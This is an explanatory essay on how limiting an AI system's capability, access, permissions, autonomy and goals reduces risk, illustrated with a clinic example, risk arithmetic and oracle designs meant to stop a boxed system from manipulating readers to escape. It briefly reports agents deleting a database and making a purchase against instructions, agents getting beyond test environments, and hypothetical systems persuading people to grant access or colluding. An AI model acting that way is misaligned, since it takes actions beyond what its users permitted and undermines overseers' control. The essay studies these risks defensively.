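# Restricting what AI systems can do and reach, and how far this reduces their risk

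## What an AI system can do, what it can reach and what it aims at

Restricting an artificial intelligence (AI) system means limiting what it can do, what it can reach or what it aims at, so that errors and misuse cause less harm. The idea is older than modern AI. Under the computer security rule of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task needs, and banks and hospitals apply much the same rule to their staff. AI raises the question of restriction again because a single system can now write letters, search records, run software and move money, and because developers cannot reliably set what such a system ends up aiming at. A system's scope is the combined breadth of what it can do, reach and aim at. People have long argued about whether a smaller scope makes a system safer, and by how much.

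Some of that argument comes from loose words. People who call a system "powerful" may mean that it is clever, that it has the password to the bank account, or that nobody is watching it. An example helps to keep these apart. Suppose a medical clinic puts a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, to work on the messages its patients send about appointments and refunds. The clinic could set it up in any of four ways:

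- (a) The model drafts replies, and staff read, correct and send them.
- (b) The model can also look things up in the appointment book.
- (c) It can also change the book, once a member of staff has approved the change.
- (d) It changes the book unattended, and sends patients their refunds.

All four versions use the same model.

### From model to agent

As Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, and the process repeats. None of these steps gives the model access to an appointment book, so it can produce the sentence "I have moved you to Friday" while the appointment stays on Thursday.

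An agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal. To build one from a language model, developers put a second program around the model. When a patient asks a clinic's agent to move a Thursday appointment, the model generates a tool call, a line of text in an agreed format that names an operation, in this case a search for free times. The program recognises the format, runs the search under the clinic's login and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model then generates another call or a reply to the patient, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the program stops it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI failures might spread, reduces one such design, ReAct, to four steps: assess, act, observe and reassess. The text that the model processes grows during the task, but its parameters, the numbers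 set by training, stay the same.

A tool call takes effect only through the program, so the clinic can also intervene there. In version (c), the program holds each change until someone at the front desk approves it, while in version (d) it makes the change immediately.

Version (a) is a tool AI, a system that returns information or plans and leaves the action to people. An oracle is a narrower kind of system that only answers questions. These systems are not fully separate from agents, because a person can do the work that a program does in an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, note that someone could turn a non-agentic system into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and telling it what happened after each action. For example, a receptionist who did whatever the drafts suggested and typed in the results would turn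 version (a) into a slow agent.

### Capability and access

Capability is what a system could accomplish if it had the means. Harding and Sharadin define it more exactly, saying that a model has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, because they take no position on whether a model can try. To test for a capability, an evaluator needs a set of cases and a rule for what counts as success. The clinic might write two hundred invented messages and an invented appointment book, and count how often the model finds a time that suits both patient and doctor. The result would apply to real patients only to the extent that the invented cases resemble theirs.

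Ability here means general ability. A baseball player sitting on the bench still has the ability to hit a home run, and a model that passes the clinic's test can manage an appointment book even in version (a), where it has none to manage. In that version it lacks access, meaning a channel through which to affect the world, such as a tool, an account, a network or a person. Much of the literature calls access "affordances". Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* defines affordances as the things that determine which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express.

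Bengio and colleagues illustrate the gap with locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. They write that such a person may be highly intelligent and yet have no affordances. This slightly overstates the person's isolation, because many people with the syndrome can still blink or move their eyes, and with a patient helper they can dictate letters and give instructions. The corrected comparison fits AI better, since a system on an isolated computer still has its operators, which Bengio and colleagues themselves count as a degree of access. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) calls an environment "mediated" when every effect on the outside world passes through a human who interprets the output or acts on it. Version (a) works this way. If the model drafts a wrong dosage and a tired nurse sends it, the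 error still reaches the patient.

Writers use "capabilities" in different senses. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, applies the word to the actions a system can carry out with its tools, such as running code or searching the internet. In this sense, the clinic's system gains capabilities between (a) and (d), but in Harding and Sharadin's sense it gains none, because they identify the model with its core function and treat everything around it as background conditions. Someone who mixes the two senses may think that choosing a weaker model and cutting a connection are the same precaution.

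### Access and permission

A permission is a rule about how a system may use an access channel. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on how people might lose control of AI systems, distinguish permission from access using the example of a social media site. A system might be able to reach the site and read posts but have no permission to publish. It might also have permission to publish but be unable to use it because it has no connection to the site.

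At the clinic, permission and access can differ depending on how someone sets up version (b). If the program's login can only read the appointment book, no text the model generates can alter an entry. If the clinic instead uses an ordinary staff login because one is already available, and adds a line to the model's instructions telling it to change nothing, the permission is the same but the model now has the access of version (c), with no approval step. Only the model's compliance with that instruction then protects the book.

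AI systems do not always comply with limits on what they may do. Stix and colleagues cite an AI system that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. They also cite Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use websites for its user. It made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible actions such as buying things. Both systems had the access they needed to do something they had no permission to do. The damage was small and containable, and Stix and colleagues class both cases as "deviation", well below what they would call loss of control.

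Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a read-only login prevents direct modification, but that harm can still come through people who rely on the output or through connected systems with broader permissions. Version (b) adds a route to harm that version (a) lacked, because the text the model works from now includes other patients' appointments, and a draft to one patient could disclose another's visit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give their lowest score for causal impact to a system that can only observe. A small additional ability is enough to take a system out of that category, and the clinic's system is outside it because it writes to people as well as reading.

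### Autonomy and generality

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a human deciding each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade it by the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. In version (d), the clinic's staff are observers. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make without changing the model or its tools. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised.

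Generality is the range of domains in which a system is competent. It is distinct from autonomy, though some published scales tie the two together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, notes that the levels of autonomy that Morris and colleagues set out in 2023 correlate with their levels of generality. This may be reasonable as a forecast, but it is unreliable as a description of any particular system. The clinic's model could also draft a lease or explain a tax form, and it is just as general in version (a), where staff check every word, as in version (d), where they check nothing. A driverless taxi, by contrast, has high autonomy and little generality, since it can cross a city with nobody at the wheel but has no other competence.

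Capability and generality, then, belong to the model and do not move between the four versions. The rest does:

| Version | Access | Permission | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Drafts replies | The staff who read the drafts | Propose text | Very low: staff decide on every message |
| (b) Reads the book | Adds the appointment book, read-only | Look up appointments | Low: only the look-ups run unchecked |
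| (c) Changes the book after approval | Adds the ability to edit entries | Edit an entry once staff approve | Limited: the system selects a change, staff decide |
| (d) Changes the book unattended, sends refunds | Adds the payment account | Edit and pay without approval | High: staff learn of actions afterwards |

Moving from (c) to (d) gives the system no new access to the appointment book. The clinic removes the approval step, so the system can now make changes that nobody has checked. Something similar can happen without any decision if the staff in version (c) start clicking "approve" without reading. In that case the system's permission stays the same but its autonomy rises. The payment account adds a different risk, because money sent to the wrong account may not be recoverable, whereas staff can restore a wrongly moved appointment. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong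 and colleagues, 2026), a scheme from ExxonMobil for deciding how much an agent may do, makes a similar contrast between a coding agent, whose changes to stored code a person can reverse, and an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process.

### Goals and training objectives

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at. The word need not imply that the system wants anything, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of agents explicitly does not rely on human-like mental states. The clinic can give all four versions the same goal by instructing them to deal with patients' messages about appointments and refunds. It could also change only the goal. The instruction "Offer this patient another time" is complete once the patient has one, but "Keep the book full" is never complete, and double-booking or making cancellation difficult would serve it. Open-ended goals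 also introduce the idea of instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation, which help with many other goals.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise a score, called the training objective. According to Bengio and colleagues, current general-purpose systems are trained mainly to predict how a text continues and to give answers that human raters like. Training does not write a goal into the model, and the model's behaviour may end up serving a goal other than raising the score.

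If raters score thousands of replies to patients, and in nearly all of them the accurate reply is also the reassuring one, a model that scores well may have learned to produce either accurate replies or reassuring ones, and the score won't show which. The difference would appear when a patient asking to reschedule mentions chest pain and the accurate reply is not reassuring. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves as intended in training and testing but its learned goal diverges from the intended one in use. They distinguish it from misspecification, in which the stated goal itself can be read in ways that nobody intended, as "keep the book full" can. Either can produce misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, and it doesn't require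 such a mismatch, because the system may be doing just what its user asked.

### Three ways to restrict a system

Developers can train a system to be less capable. Whoever deploys it can give it fewer connections, or tighter permissions on the ones it has. Either can give it narrower goals. Bengio and colleagues list measures roughly along these lines: making a system's knowledge narrow and specialised, reducing the scope of its actions, and ensuring that it can plan only over a short horizon. The last measure falls under both capability and goals, because a system that cannot plan past this evening can do less and also aims at nearer outcomes.

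For the clinic, a system trained to do less would handle appointment messages but be unable to write software or discuss drug interactions. Somebody has to train such a system, because no setting on a general model will produce it. But a limit of this kind remains wherever the model is run, whereas limits on access and permissions apply only to one deployment. The difference is greatest for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions. A clinic may keep such a model at version (a) for years while someone else builds version (d), or something worse, around another copy.

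The clinic itself controls the system's connections. Stix and colleagues recommend that policymakers start with connections, because researchers have not agreed which capabilities, at what level, would allow a loss of control, while anyone deploying a system can ask whether its task requires a given connection. They do not expect this to be enough indefinitely, because they argue that the benefits of wider access will grow and that more advanced systems may become able to persuade people to grant it.

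Narrower goals are the easiest restriction to write down but the hardest to verify. The clinic can read its own instruction, but it has no comparable way to read the goals the model learned in training.

Restricting what an AI system can do, what it can reach or what it aims at makes it less useful. If removing any one of the three were enough to remove the danger, a developer could choose the one whose loss reduces usefulness least. Sienicki and Sienicki express a system's potential for consequential action as a function of capability, autonomy, access, persistence (how long its activity continues) and strategic competence (how well it adapts when others respond). They don't specify the function's form or a scale for it, and they don't assume that raising any one factor always raises the danger. Their function therefore leaves open which of the three restrictions lowers risk, and by how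 much.

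## How capability, access and goals combine into risk

One influential view is that catastrophe requires capability, access and a goal together, so removing any one of them prevents it. If so, a developer could safely build a highly capable system by leaving it unconnected, or by connecting it but ensuring it has no goals.

Bengio and colleagues state the claim most fully. They describe an agent as resting on three "pillars": affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, which correspond roughly to access, goals and capability. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers that concern them, chiefly an irreversible loss of human control. They conclude that removing any one would be enough to reduce most kinds of loss-of-control risk, citing a 2024 workshop talk by the AI researcher David Krueger.

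Bengio and colleagues' third condition is that the system has goals of any kind, though people often repeat the claim with "a harmful goal" instead. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning. They want to remove goals altogether because nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals reliably, and because they expect even a harmless goal to lead to dangerous instrumental goals.

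If a disaster requires a system with the necessary capability, access and goals, removing any one of the three prevents it. The disaster is also no more likely than the least likely of the three. If there is a 1% chance that a system has the access it would need to cause a disaster, the chance that it causes one is at most 1%, however capable it is and whatever its goals.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that capability, access and goals come in degrees. A system with half its former access may still have enough to cause a disaster. They argue that eliminating one of the three would be enough to prevent disaster, but because reductions may be only partial, they restrict both goals and access in their own design, a system that only estimates how probable an answer is. The second restriction provides redundancy.

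Sienicki and Sienicki, in their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, claim less. For a system acting on its own, they write:

capability + autonomy + access → potential for consequential external action

The plus signs mean that the properties are combined, not summed, and the arrow points only to the potential for catastrophe. The paper introduces misaligned behaviour and weak safeguards separately, when it describes how such a system might cause a catastrophe. It says that the properties are not a checklist for every kind of catastrophe, and that having them all is not sufficient for one.

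They also resist multiplying the factors together. A product is zero whenever any factor is zero, so using one assumes that harm requires every factor, and they think this assumption would need its own justification for each route to harm. As an illustration, they offer an S-shaped curve, which adds up contributions from the factors and converts the total *u* into a score between 0 and 1 by the formula $1/(1+e^{-u})$. The difference can be shown with invented numbers, leaving out their terms for interactions between factors. If the total starts at −6, and capability, autonomy and access each add 3 when fully present, the score is 0.95 with all three, 0.5 with two and 0.05 with one. Removing access roughly halves the score, whereas it would reduce a product to zero. Nobody has fitted either formula to data, so the choice between them has to depend on whether harm can occur without the missing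 factor.

Ordinary accidents can often happen without the combination of capability, access and a harmful goal. An agent that refunds the wrong patient because two share a name has no harmful goal. Stix and colleagues call such failures "pure malfunctions" and expect them to happen occasionally even if someone solves misalignment. Accidents don't need much capability either, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, broad access and poor oversight can give a limited model substantial influence. They do need access, at least if access includes the people who act on what a system tells them. The claim that risk requires all three therefore best fits disasters in which a system pursues its own aim against human resistance, which would take the skill to plan, the means to act and a goal.

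### A numerical case

Access also affects how much an accident costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the clinic's agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year and misdirects 1 in 1,000, so that 10 go wrong. If its login reaches only the account of the patient it is dealing with, each error costs 200 euros. If the login reaches the whole database, a misdirected command can alter everybody's records, and each error costs 200,000 euros. The expected loss is the number of tasks, times the error rate, times the cost of an error:

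| What the login reaches | 1 task in 1,000 goes wrong | 1 task in 2,000 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 2,000 euros | 1,000 euros |
| The whole database | 2,000,000 euros | 1,000,000 euros |

Halving the error rate saves half the loss, whichever login the agent has. Narrowing the login divides the loss by 1,000.

By this formula, an error rate 1,000 times lower would reduce the risk exactly as much as the narrower login, and with other figures it could reduce the risk more. But the clinic can narrow a login in an afternoon and check the result by trying to open a second account. The lower error rate would require the agent to misdirect no more than one task in a million, which is very hard to confirm. After *n* tasks without an error, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate of one in a million would therefore take about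 3 million flawless tasks, which is 300 years of this clinic's work.

Stix and colleagues similarly argue that a malfunction in a high-stakes deployment, such as in a power grid or armed forces, will probably do more harm than one elsewhere, though it is not necessarily more likely. They contrast a military system that only scans and transliterates archive documents with one that helps select targets. A rate of misreading that would be a nuisance in the archive could kill people in the targeting system.

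The clinic's saving depends on the agent working just as well through the narrow login, which it may not. An agent that cannot see other patients' entries cannot tell which times are free, so it has to leave the task to staff or guess, which can lead to more errors.

### Worst-case harm and expected harm

Restricting access can therefore raise expected harm (the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is), but it cannot raise the worst possible harm, as a short proof shows.

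Let *A* be the set of everything a system could do through its access, where each member is a whole course of action from the first step to the last. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm that course *a* would do in the least favourable circumstances. The worst possible harm is the largest of these values:

$$W(A) = \max_{a \in A} h(a)$$

If the system gains more options, so that *A* grows into a larger set *B*, the most harmful course of action in *A* is still available in *B*. The extra options can therefore leave the worst case unchanged or make it worse, but they cannot improve it, so $W(A) \le W(B)$.

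Giving the clinic's agent an option meant for safety, such as an "undo" command, does not lower the worst case, because the agent can still make the most damaging change and never undo it. A backup that runs every night whatever the agent does can lower the worst case, because it makes the agent's existing options less harmful without adding new ones.

Expected harm depends on which options the system takes, so more access can reduce expected harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two patients share a name and the agent must work out which one has written. Without access to their records it guesses, and it gets 1 message in 10 wrong at a cost of 200 euros, an average of 20 euros a message. With read access it can compare dates of birth, so it gets only 1 in 100 wrong, an average of 2 euros. But read access also makes it possible to send a patient someone else's medical record, a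 harm of 5,000 euros. The agent does this once in 10,000 messages, which adds an average of 50 cents a message. Expected harm has fallen from 20 euros to 2.50, while the worst possible harm from one message has risen from 200 euros to 5,000.

Most clinics would accept that exchange, and probably should. A power grid operator might refuse a similar one, because a good average result doesn't make up for a failure that nobody can repair.

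The definition of *W*(*A*) contains no term for the system's goals, so the limit is the same whether the system learned the goal its developers intended, learned a different one, received a malicious instruction or broke down. Narrowing a system's goals changes which actions it is likely to take, which can greatly reduce expected harm. But a clinic that cannot inspect the goals its model has learned cannot rule out any action the login allows. The strongest reason for starting with access is that it is the one restriction whose effect on the worst case doesn't depend on knowing the system's goals.

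Working out how large *W*(*A*) is can be much harder than proving that it exists, partly because permissions combine. Reading records harms nobody by itself, and neither does sending e-mail, but an agent with both permissions can send the records to a stranger. Stix and colleagues advise anyone granting access to consider every action it could enable. The clinic can do that for a login to a single account, but not easily for a channel that leads to a person, because the harm then depends on what that person can do and might agree to do. If the agent can write to a receptionist who has a full staff login, its worst case includes whatever it could persuade the receptionist to do with that login.

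### When a system can gain access it was not given

The most serious objection to the conjunctive claim is that capability, access and goals are not independent, as the receptionist's login suggests. A capable system may obtain access that nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system beyond human control might pay people to carry out tasks, influence leaders or break into infrastructure. Its goals matter too, because access is useful for almost any aim and is therefore a likely instrumental goal.

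The probability that all three conditions hold is the probability that the system is capable enough, times the probability that it has access *given that it is capable*, times the probability that it has a harmful aim given both. With invented values of 1 in 2 for capability, 1 in 100 for access and 1 in 10 for the aim, the result is 1 in 2,000. But if the figure for access came from observing weaker systems, and a system this capable would obtain access in half of all cases under the same rules, the result is 1 in 40, which is fifty times higher.

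Stix and colleagues include this possibility in what they call a "state of vulnerability". Society reaches that state when advanced AI systems have acquired, or could acquire on their own, enough access, permissions, resources and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The worry is more than theoretical, because agents got beyond the limits of their test environments in several incidents in 2026.

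People can also widen a system's access. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that operators may expand a system's role after deployment, so its initial restrictions are only partial evidence of the limits it will have later.

The worst-case result still holds despite this objection, but it is harder to use, because the set *A* has to include every course of action the system could manage, including those that begin with obtaining someone's password. An evaluator needs to know something about the system's capability to decide what belongs in the set, and access limits were appealing partly because they seemed to make this unnecessary. How much of that appeal remains depends on how the clinic enforces its limits. An instruction not to open other accounts works only while the model complies. If the database itself rejects the login, the limit holds until the system finds a weakness in the database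 or persuades someone to issue a login with more access. Both take skill, and testers can try both beforehand.

The clinic can also benefit from the fact that a system's capability depends partly on its access. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that access to a database can supply information missing from a model's training, and that an outside service can carry out an operation the model could otherwise only describe. Removing such access makes the deployed system less capable, and so less able to get the access back.

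### Copies, users and accumulated harm

The numerical case also assumed that the year's ten errors were unrelated, but copies of one model may fail together. Suppose a supplier runs the clinic's agent at 10,000 clinics, where each copy performs one task a day. On one day in 1,000, a flaw in the shared model makes every copy fail. The average is still 10 errors per 10,000 tasks, but there are no errors on 999 days and 10,000 on the remaining day. That day costs 2 million euros with the narrow login and 2 billion with the wide one.

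Narrow access still divides the loss by 1,000. But the limit of 200 euros per error looked reassuring at one clinic and did not prevent a loss of 2 million euros across all the clinics. A supplier has to add up the worst cases of all the copies that could fail at once. It can reduce this total by, for example, sending each new version to a few clinics first.

Shared flaws weaken safeguards too. If two reviewers each miss 1 dangerous action in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same action only once in 10,000. If both are copies of one model, they may overlook exactly the same actions, in which case the second adds nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for stronger authorisation with fewer shared weaknesses as the possible consequences grow. The same applies to Bengio and colleagues' redundancy, because two restrictions give their full combined benefit only if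 no single fault can defeat both. Bengio and colleagues also warn that systems with narrow abilities could collude, in which case the limits on each one's skills would be a poor guide to what they could do together.

Misuse differs because a person supplies the goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could ask their goalless system for help with designing a biological weapon or with propaganda to sway an election. Their conclusion about removing one pillar applies to loss of control, not to misuse. Sienicki and Sienicki also leave autonomy out of their short list of factors for misuse, which includes capability, access, the severity of the misuse and the weakness of safeguards. They add that the means of acting on a system's help may lie entirely outside the AI deployment.

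The claim that risk requires capability, access and a harmful goal together can still hold if we count the person and the machine as a single system. The person brings the harmful goal and often the access, in the form of money, equipment or colleagues, and the machine contributes capability. But cutting the machine's connections or removing its goals then does not help if the person already supplies both. The useful restrictions keep the capability from the person, by making the model less capable, making it refuse certain requests or limiting who may use it. Bengio and colleagues propose a form of refusal in which another copy of their system estimates how likely an answer is to cause harm and blocks it above a set threshold. They say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

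Small harms can also add up even when no system has wide access. An agent that overcharges 2 million patients by one euro each does as much financial damage as the ten database errors did. A limit on each transaction would not prevent this, though a limit on the total might.

Some harm builds up without an obvious total to limit. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how institutions might hand over one decision after another to automated systems that seem more efficient or reliable, until people can no longer challenge the results or change the arrangement. Each handover could be reasonable when it happened. If every clinic in a region gave its appointment book to its own unattended agent and dismissed the staff who could run it by hand, the region could not switch the agents off without closing its clinics. This could happen even though each agent had access to only one clinic and none needed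 a harmful goal.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat delegation as a catastrophe only if people permanently lose meaningful influence and any realistic way of getting it back. To guard against this, they recommend retaining expertise, independent infrastructure, workable alternatives and people's ability to contest decisions. A clinic following this advice would keep some staff who could run the appointment book without the agent, however limited the agent's access was.

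## Systems that only answer questions

The simplest way to limit a system's access is to let it only answer questions. The clinic's version (a) comes close, because the model drafts and people do the rest. A system that only answers questions cannot delete a record or move money, so it can cause harm only through people who read its answers.

Writers on AI call systems of this kind "oracles" or "tool AI", and the two terms differ on whether the system may have goals. An oracle only answers questions, but it may still have goals, and the only thing to stop it from pursuing them is its lack of any channel other than its answers. Tool AI leaves the action to people, and those who recommend it usually mean a system with no goals at all. The difference matters for safety because a system with goals may choose answers for their effect on the reader.

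### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI while explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute hoped to find a way to give a vastly superhuman system goals that would be good for people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster from such a system above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its design, because the plan relied on a complex theory that nobody could test first. He thought developers should build tool AI instead, which would be more like Google Maps.

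Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by writing each as a short list of instructions. Both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. An agent then carries out *A*, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what *A* is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions scored well. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. A tool is never instructed to maximise *P* in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect its summary to deceive anyone. He contrasted tools with the oracles he had read about, which he took to be agents locked in a box.

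He also answered the objection that a tool would have to collect data itself, as an agent does. Because *D* is fixed, a tool that needs more data can only report what to collect and why, and people then decide whether to collect it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied within a few months. He allowed that tool AI might turn out to be the right choice, but objected that its safety rested on English words such as "summarise", and that problems appear when somebody has to turn them into mathematics. There are many ways to explain a plan, so the system needs a standard for choosing among them. If the standard is how closely the user's beliefs match the facts after reading, the system has to model the user and search for the text that will change the user's mind in a particular way. The explanation step, which was supposed to be harmless, would then involve the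 kind of search that people fear in an agent.

Other standards have their own faults. If the system scores explanations by how good the outcome is, a false explanation that leads people to a good outcome scores well. If it scores predictions by whether they come true, a self-fulfilling prediction scores well.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the calculating step could stay simple. A general planner cannot check every possible plan, so it has to find clever ways to search. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. People took about 15 years to prove that one position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that planned better than people would have to do this kind of research itself, probably by writing and running its own programs.

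Language models have since supported part of each position. They became useful across many subjects while mostly producing text for people to read, much as Karnofsky expected of software. But they do not have his two separate steps. A language model has no list of scored actions to display, and when a user asks it to explain a plan, the explanation is more text from the same process that produced the plan. Yudkowsky asked how a system selects its explanations, and part of the answer in practice is that training on human ratings favours the ones readers like.

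### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle in *Thinking inside the box*, and concluded that even a system limited to answering questions presents considerable challenges. One approach is boxing, which means isolating the computer so that it can affect the outside world only through a single output channel. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed a perfect box and asked what danger the answers could still pose.

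Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle acts to maximise a reward, escaping from its box would bring it the highest possible reward, and at least one answer it could give would eventually lead somebody to let it out. Such an oracle would give an answer that gets it out, whatever the question was. They then looked for ways to change the reward, or the range of answers, to prevent this.

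Their counterfactual oracle works like this at the clinic:

1. Staff ask about something that software can measure later, such as the number of patients who will miss an appointment next Monday. Call this number *F*.
2. The oracle produces an answer, *o*.
3. Nearly always, the oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do staff read *o*.
4. On rare occasions, chosen at random, software erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system waits until Monday, counts *F*, and rewards the oracle according to how close *o* came.

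If *E* stands for an erasure, and $I_E$ equals 1 when one occurs and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F,o)$$

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best average score to an honest estimate. A common choice is $S = -(F-o)^2$. Its average over the erased cases is

$$-\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\big)^2$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the number is. The answer cannot change it, because nobody has read the answer in these cases. The oracle therefore scores best by setting *o* to $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the average number of missed appointments when staff have seen no forecast. It gains no reward from influencing staff, because its reward is already fixed at zero when they read the answer. This holds only if the oracle cannot tamper with the random draw or the automatic scorer.

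The forecasts can look wrong. Suppose 12 patients would miss their appointments if staff did nothing. Staff read "12" and send reminders, and only 5 patients fail to appear. The forecast was off by 7, but staff got the warning they needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out more generally that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, whereas an oracle rewarded for being right may phrase its answers to be self-fulfilling. It also describes a later variant that erases answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so real users don't have to lose any.

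Armstrong and O'Rourke tried their design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors and customers saw it, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6, with a published forecast of 6, made 7.8. The network learned only from erased cases. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published forecasts, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast.

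The design prevents an oracle from being rewarded for forecasts that make themselves true. By the same arithmetic, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to forecast a profit of 10.5 for that company, because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, but publishing it would have caused much of the profit.

Counterfactual oracles suit questions about things that happen anyway and that software can measure. They can answer several such questions at once, and the answers can be any length. They do much worse with advice. An oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment will work only if the clinic gives the treatment even when the answer is erased, because otherwise there is no result to score. Staff also must not consult a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle's best answer would then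 be a forecast of what happens once they have read the second one's. The clinic has to accept a few Mondays without a forecast, which does little harm for missed appointments but might do more for an epidemic.

### An oracle with very little to say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information the reader receives. The builder writes a list of permitted answers, and the oracle picks one. A choice between yes and no carries 1 bit of information, and a choice among 16 answers carries 4, because $2^4 = 16$. The builder can make sure that no answer on the list would lead to an escape, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and keep every answer shorter than that. That estimate is the weak point, because the builder must judge what a far more intelligent system could do with a few characters.

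Even short answers can carry a long message if there are enough of them. A clinic that puts 100 questions to an oracle with 16 possible answers receives 400 bits, enough for about 50 characters of ordinary text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the reward for each answer to depend on that answer alone, so that the oracle gains nothing by spreading a message over several replies. Using more oracles does not solve the problem. If people trust an oracle with at most 5 bits, and a question has 1,024 possible answers (10 bits), two oracles could supply 5 bits each. But unless the builder can verify and reward the first half before running the second oracle, the two might produce halves that are harmless separately but dangerous when combined.

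People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so giving an answer can make it come true. If the oracle predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price. The design is safest for questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it, and least safe for those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

But it can help with choices that no automatic system could score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of picking the most promising research project from a list. A funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, then later reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgment can be as subjective as they like. A clinic could use the same method to choose among 16 versions of a reminder letter.

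Neither design can do most of what people now use chatbots for. A working program or a letter to a patient is far longer than 4 bits, and no number observed later shows how good it was. Ordinary chatbots write long, open-ended text and are trained partly on their readers' ratings, so they have neither of the protections that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed.

### What text can do to a reader

When a system can affect the world only through the people who read its answers, its risk depends partly on how well it can persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements so far of how well AI systems persuade people compared with skilled human persuaders. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

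In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. An AI system or a human then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, and they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top tenth of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

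| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. That narrowed the gap, but AI still led by 4.1 points. Without restrictions, the models wrote almost 300 words per message within a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. Once restricted to messages of human length at human speed, the AI systems did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

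The result fits the reasoning behind the low-bandwidth oracle, since sending less text made the system less persuasive. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12, and across groups the number of claims closely tracked the change in opinion. But the restricted models still shifted people's opinions by nearly 10 points, using 50-word messages that carry far more information than 4 bits.

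False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' judgments of whether their partner had lied were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

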